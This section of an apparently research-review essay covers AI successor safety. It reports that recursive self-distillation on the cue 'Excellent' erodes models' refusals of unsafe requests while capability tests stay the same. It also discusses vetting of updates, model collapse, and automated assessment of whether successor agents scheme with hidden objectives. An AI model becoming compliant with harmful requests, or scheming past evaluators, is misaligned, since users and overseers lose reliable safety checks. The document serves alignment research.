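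Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, changed the model itself through repeated self-distillation. In each round, a model trains to behave without a cue as it would with one, and the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. They used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely, and the cue was just the word "Excellent". On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for one model and from 31% to 97% for another. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following remained intact, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

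These figures describe the worst part of training, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the stage with the highest misalignment scores on validation data. Compliance reached only 47% to 57% when the models trained on answers they had written without the cue. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but harmless prompts that a search had selected to cause it did. Each round is one training step on one prompt, so training a single successor can include many rounds.

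### Checking each update before accepting it

If a laboratory cannot predict how its successors will turn out, it can test each one and reject the bad ones. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, studied a small version of this in simple grid worlds. The existing check looked only at the task score and the number of steps. In one world, the agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate programs reached the goal with the same score in the same number of steps, so no rule that used only those two numbers could have identified the two that displaced the sushi.

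Duan and colleagues' method searches for an alternative to the candidate program that produces identical results but behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a language model whether the candidate is less safe than the alternative. The researchers followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of updates. With the existing check, 30.39% became less safe at some point. With the paired comparison, two did (0.43%), and neither was still degraded at the end.

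The unit of sampling here is the whole line of updates, which is the right unit for a claim about succession. None of the 464 lines showed lasting damage, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such damage at about 0.6% if the lines were independent. However, they share a handful of tiny environments, so the uncertainty is larger. The method helped much less with tool-using agents in customer-service conversations, where it reduced policy violations from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations.

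*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) found that checks made before an update could predict later results poorly. The agents in the study traded in simulated markets and revised their own written skills. The checks agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting updates cut the share of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly because fewer updates were accepted, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. A laboratory that used such rules while racing to build better models would have to accept missing more improvements.

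These experiments show that scores on ordinary tasks can stay level or improve while other behaviour gets worse. A laboratory would therefore have to test for each property it cares about in every generation. None of the experiments follows research agents training a more capable model that then takes over their work.

### Model collapse and what it leaves open

Some older research on succession concerns training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text that the previous generation had written. The models first lost rare kinds of content, and their output later became less varied and less accurate.

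An example shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose 1% of the original text is about an unusual subject, and each generation learns from 100 examples that copy the proportions its predecessor learned. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no examples of that subject. If it contains none, later generations cannot recover the subject, because their predecessors never produce it. By the fifth generation, the chance that the subject has vanished is about 73%.

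Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this result depends on throwing the original data away. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse did not occur in their experiments with language, image and molecule models. They also analysed linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the last, the test error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

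1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

times that of the first generation, however many follow. After 50 generations, the error would be 50 times as large in one case and less than 1.65 times as large in the other.

For training data, the remedy is thus fairly simple, which is to keep the original data. For research tasks, keeping the originals solves only part of the problem, because a laboratory's original tasks do not include the work that later generations will create. The remedy also relies on the original text remaining a correct target, and a new research question may have no such target because nobody yet knows the answer.

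Keeping good data in the mix may not preserve safety. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed random harmless prompts with the harmful ones, the model still became more compliant with unsafe requests. This failure differs from model collapse because the model kept its abilities.

### When one generation helps assess the next

So far, someone outside the line of successors has judged each generation, but laboratories may increasingly ask their agents to do that job. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which Agent N and human researchers together estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

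Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The assessment includes tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test in a laboratory reveals about an agent's behaviour in the world. Agents trained on flawed judgements of such questions will learn to repeat the errors. The errors that remain will also tend to be those that reviewers miss, because training rewards work that reviewers approve.

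Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies all find no sign of scheming, and each would do so half the time even if the agent were scheming. If the studies are independent, they reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and every study would miss a schemer. The probability then falls only to about 9%, even though each study alone would still miss a schemer half the time. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare.

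If people cannot grade these tasks reliably, one option is to train agents on similar tasks that people can grade. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design good new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because that would require grading the hard task. The other option is to break the hard task into easier parts, perhaps through a debate between agents. Some parts will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods do not handle evidence with correlated errors well.

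They are less worried about the shift between training and deployment, because a laboratory can keep training an agent on its live work. The case for continued checking relies on the same hope, which depends on someone being able to score the live work correctly. By this argument, a laboratory could have a perfect sample of its agents' tasks and still not know the failure rate.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to discount research by agents they do not fully trust. Many unreliable studies would then mostly slow progress, because they would persuade few people. Discounting the research would reduce the danger of overconfidence, but it would also leave people with little evidence about the next agent.

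### Small steps with fresh tests

The plan's defenders again rely on small steps, hoping that each agent can do the extra research needed to make a slightly more capable successor safe. The laboratory would also test every successor afresh, so it would not have to infer the sixth generation's safety from a perfect record over the first five. If testers draw 1,000 tasks from the sixth generation's own work and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for such tasks is 0.3%, regardless of how earlier generations performed.

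*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives reasons to think people could make such evaluations good enough. The agent needs to match top human experts at alignment research, which makes it easier to evaluate than a superintelligence. Much of this research is ordinary experimental science, where people can test a claim by checking its predictions and have a fairly good record of judging the work. Alignment researchers will also not be alone in working on evaluation, because companies that want agents to do biology or physics will have to solve many of the same problems.

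Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how all other work is evaluated. Thousands of agents could test which forms of debate help people find errors, or develop tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The laboratory would judge the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. If the laboratory understood how an agent's training generalises from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot, it would have some reason to trust the agent on tasks people cannot check.

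Carlsmith is more cautious about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He accepts that putting together a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but doubts that assessing the first expert-level agents will need major conceptual advances that only AI could provide. Bowkis and colleagues think that even people could get the assessment wrong, because they may misjudge how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree largely about whether people can combine many experimental results into one sound judgement. More experiments will settle this only if some have known answers to check that judgement against. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to have seen.

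Fresh tests also help less if the previous generation has shaped them. Suppose one successor in ten has a serious fault. If the tests catch 90% of such faults, the chance that at least one faulty agent gets through in five generations is about 5%. If the tests miss the same kinds of faults that the agents miss, and so catch only half, the chance is about 23%. A laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping some tests that no agent has written or seen, though people would have to write new ones as the work changed.

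Small steps also leave less time for each round of testing. If a laboratory trains three generations a year, three newer agents will have replaced the one being tested by the time it finishes a year-long project. The laboratory could delay each successor until the long tests were complete, or limit every generation to projects short enough to test before the next one arrives.
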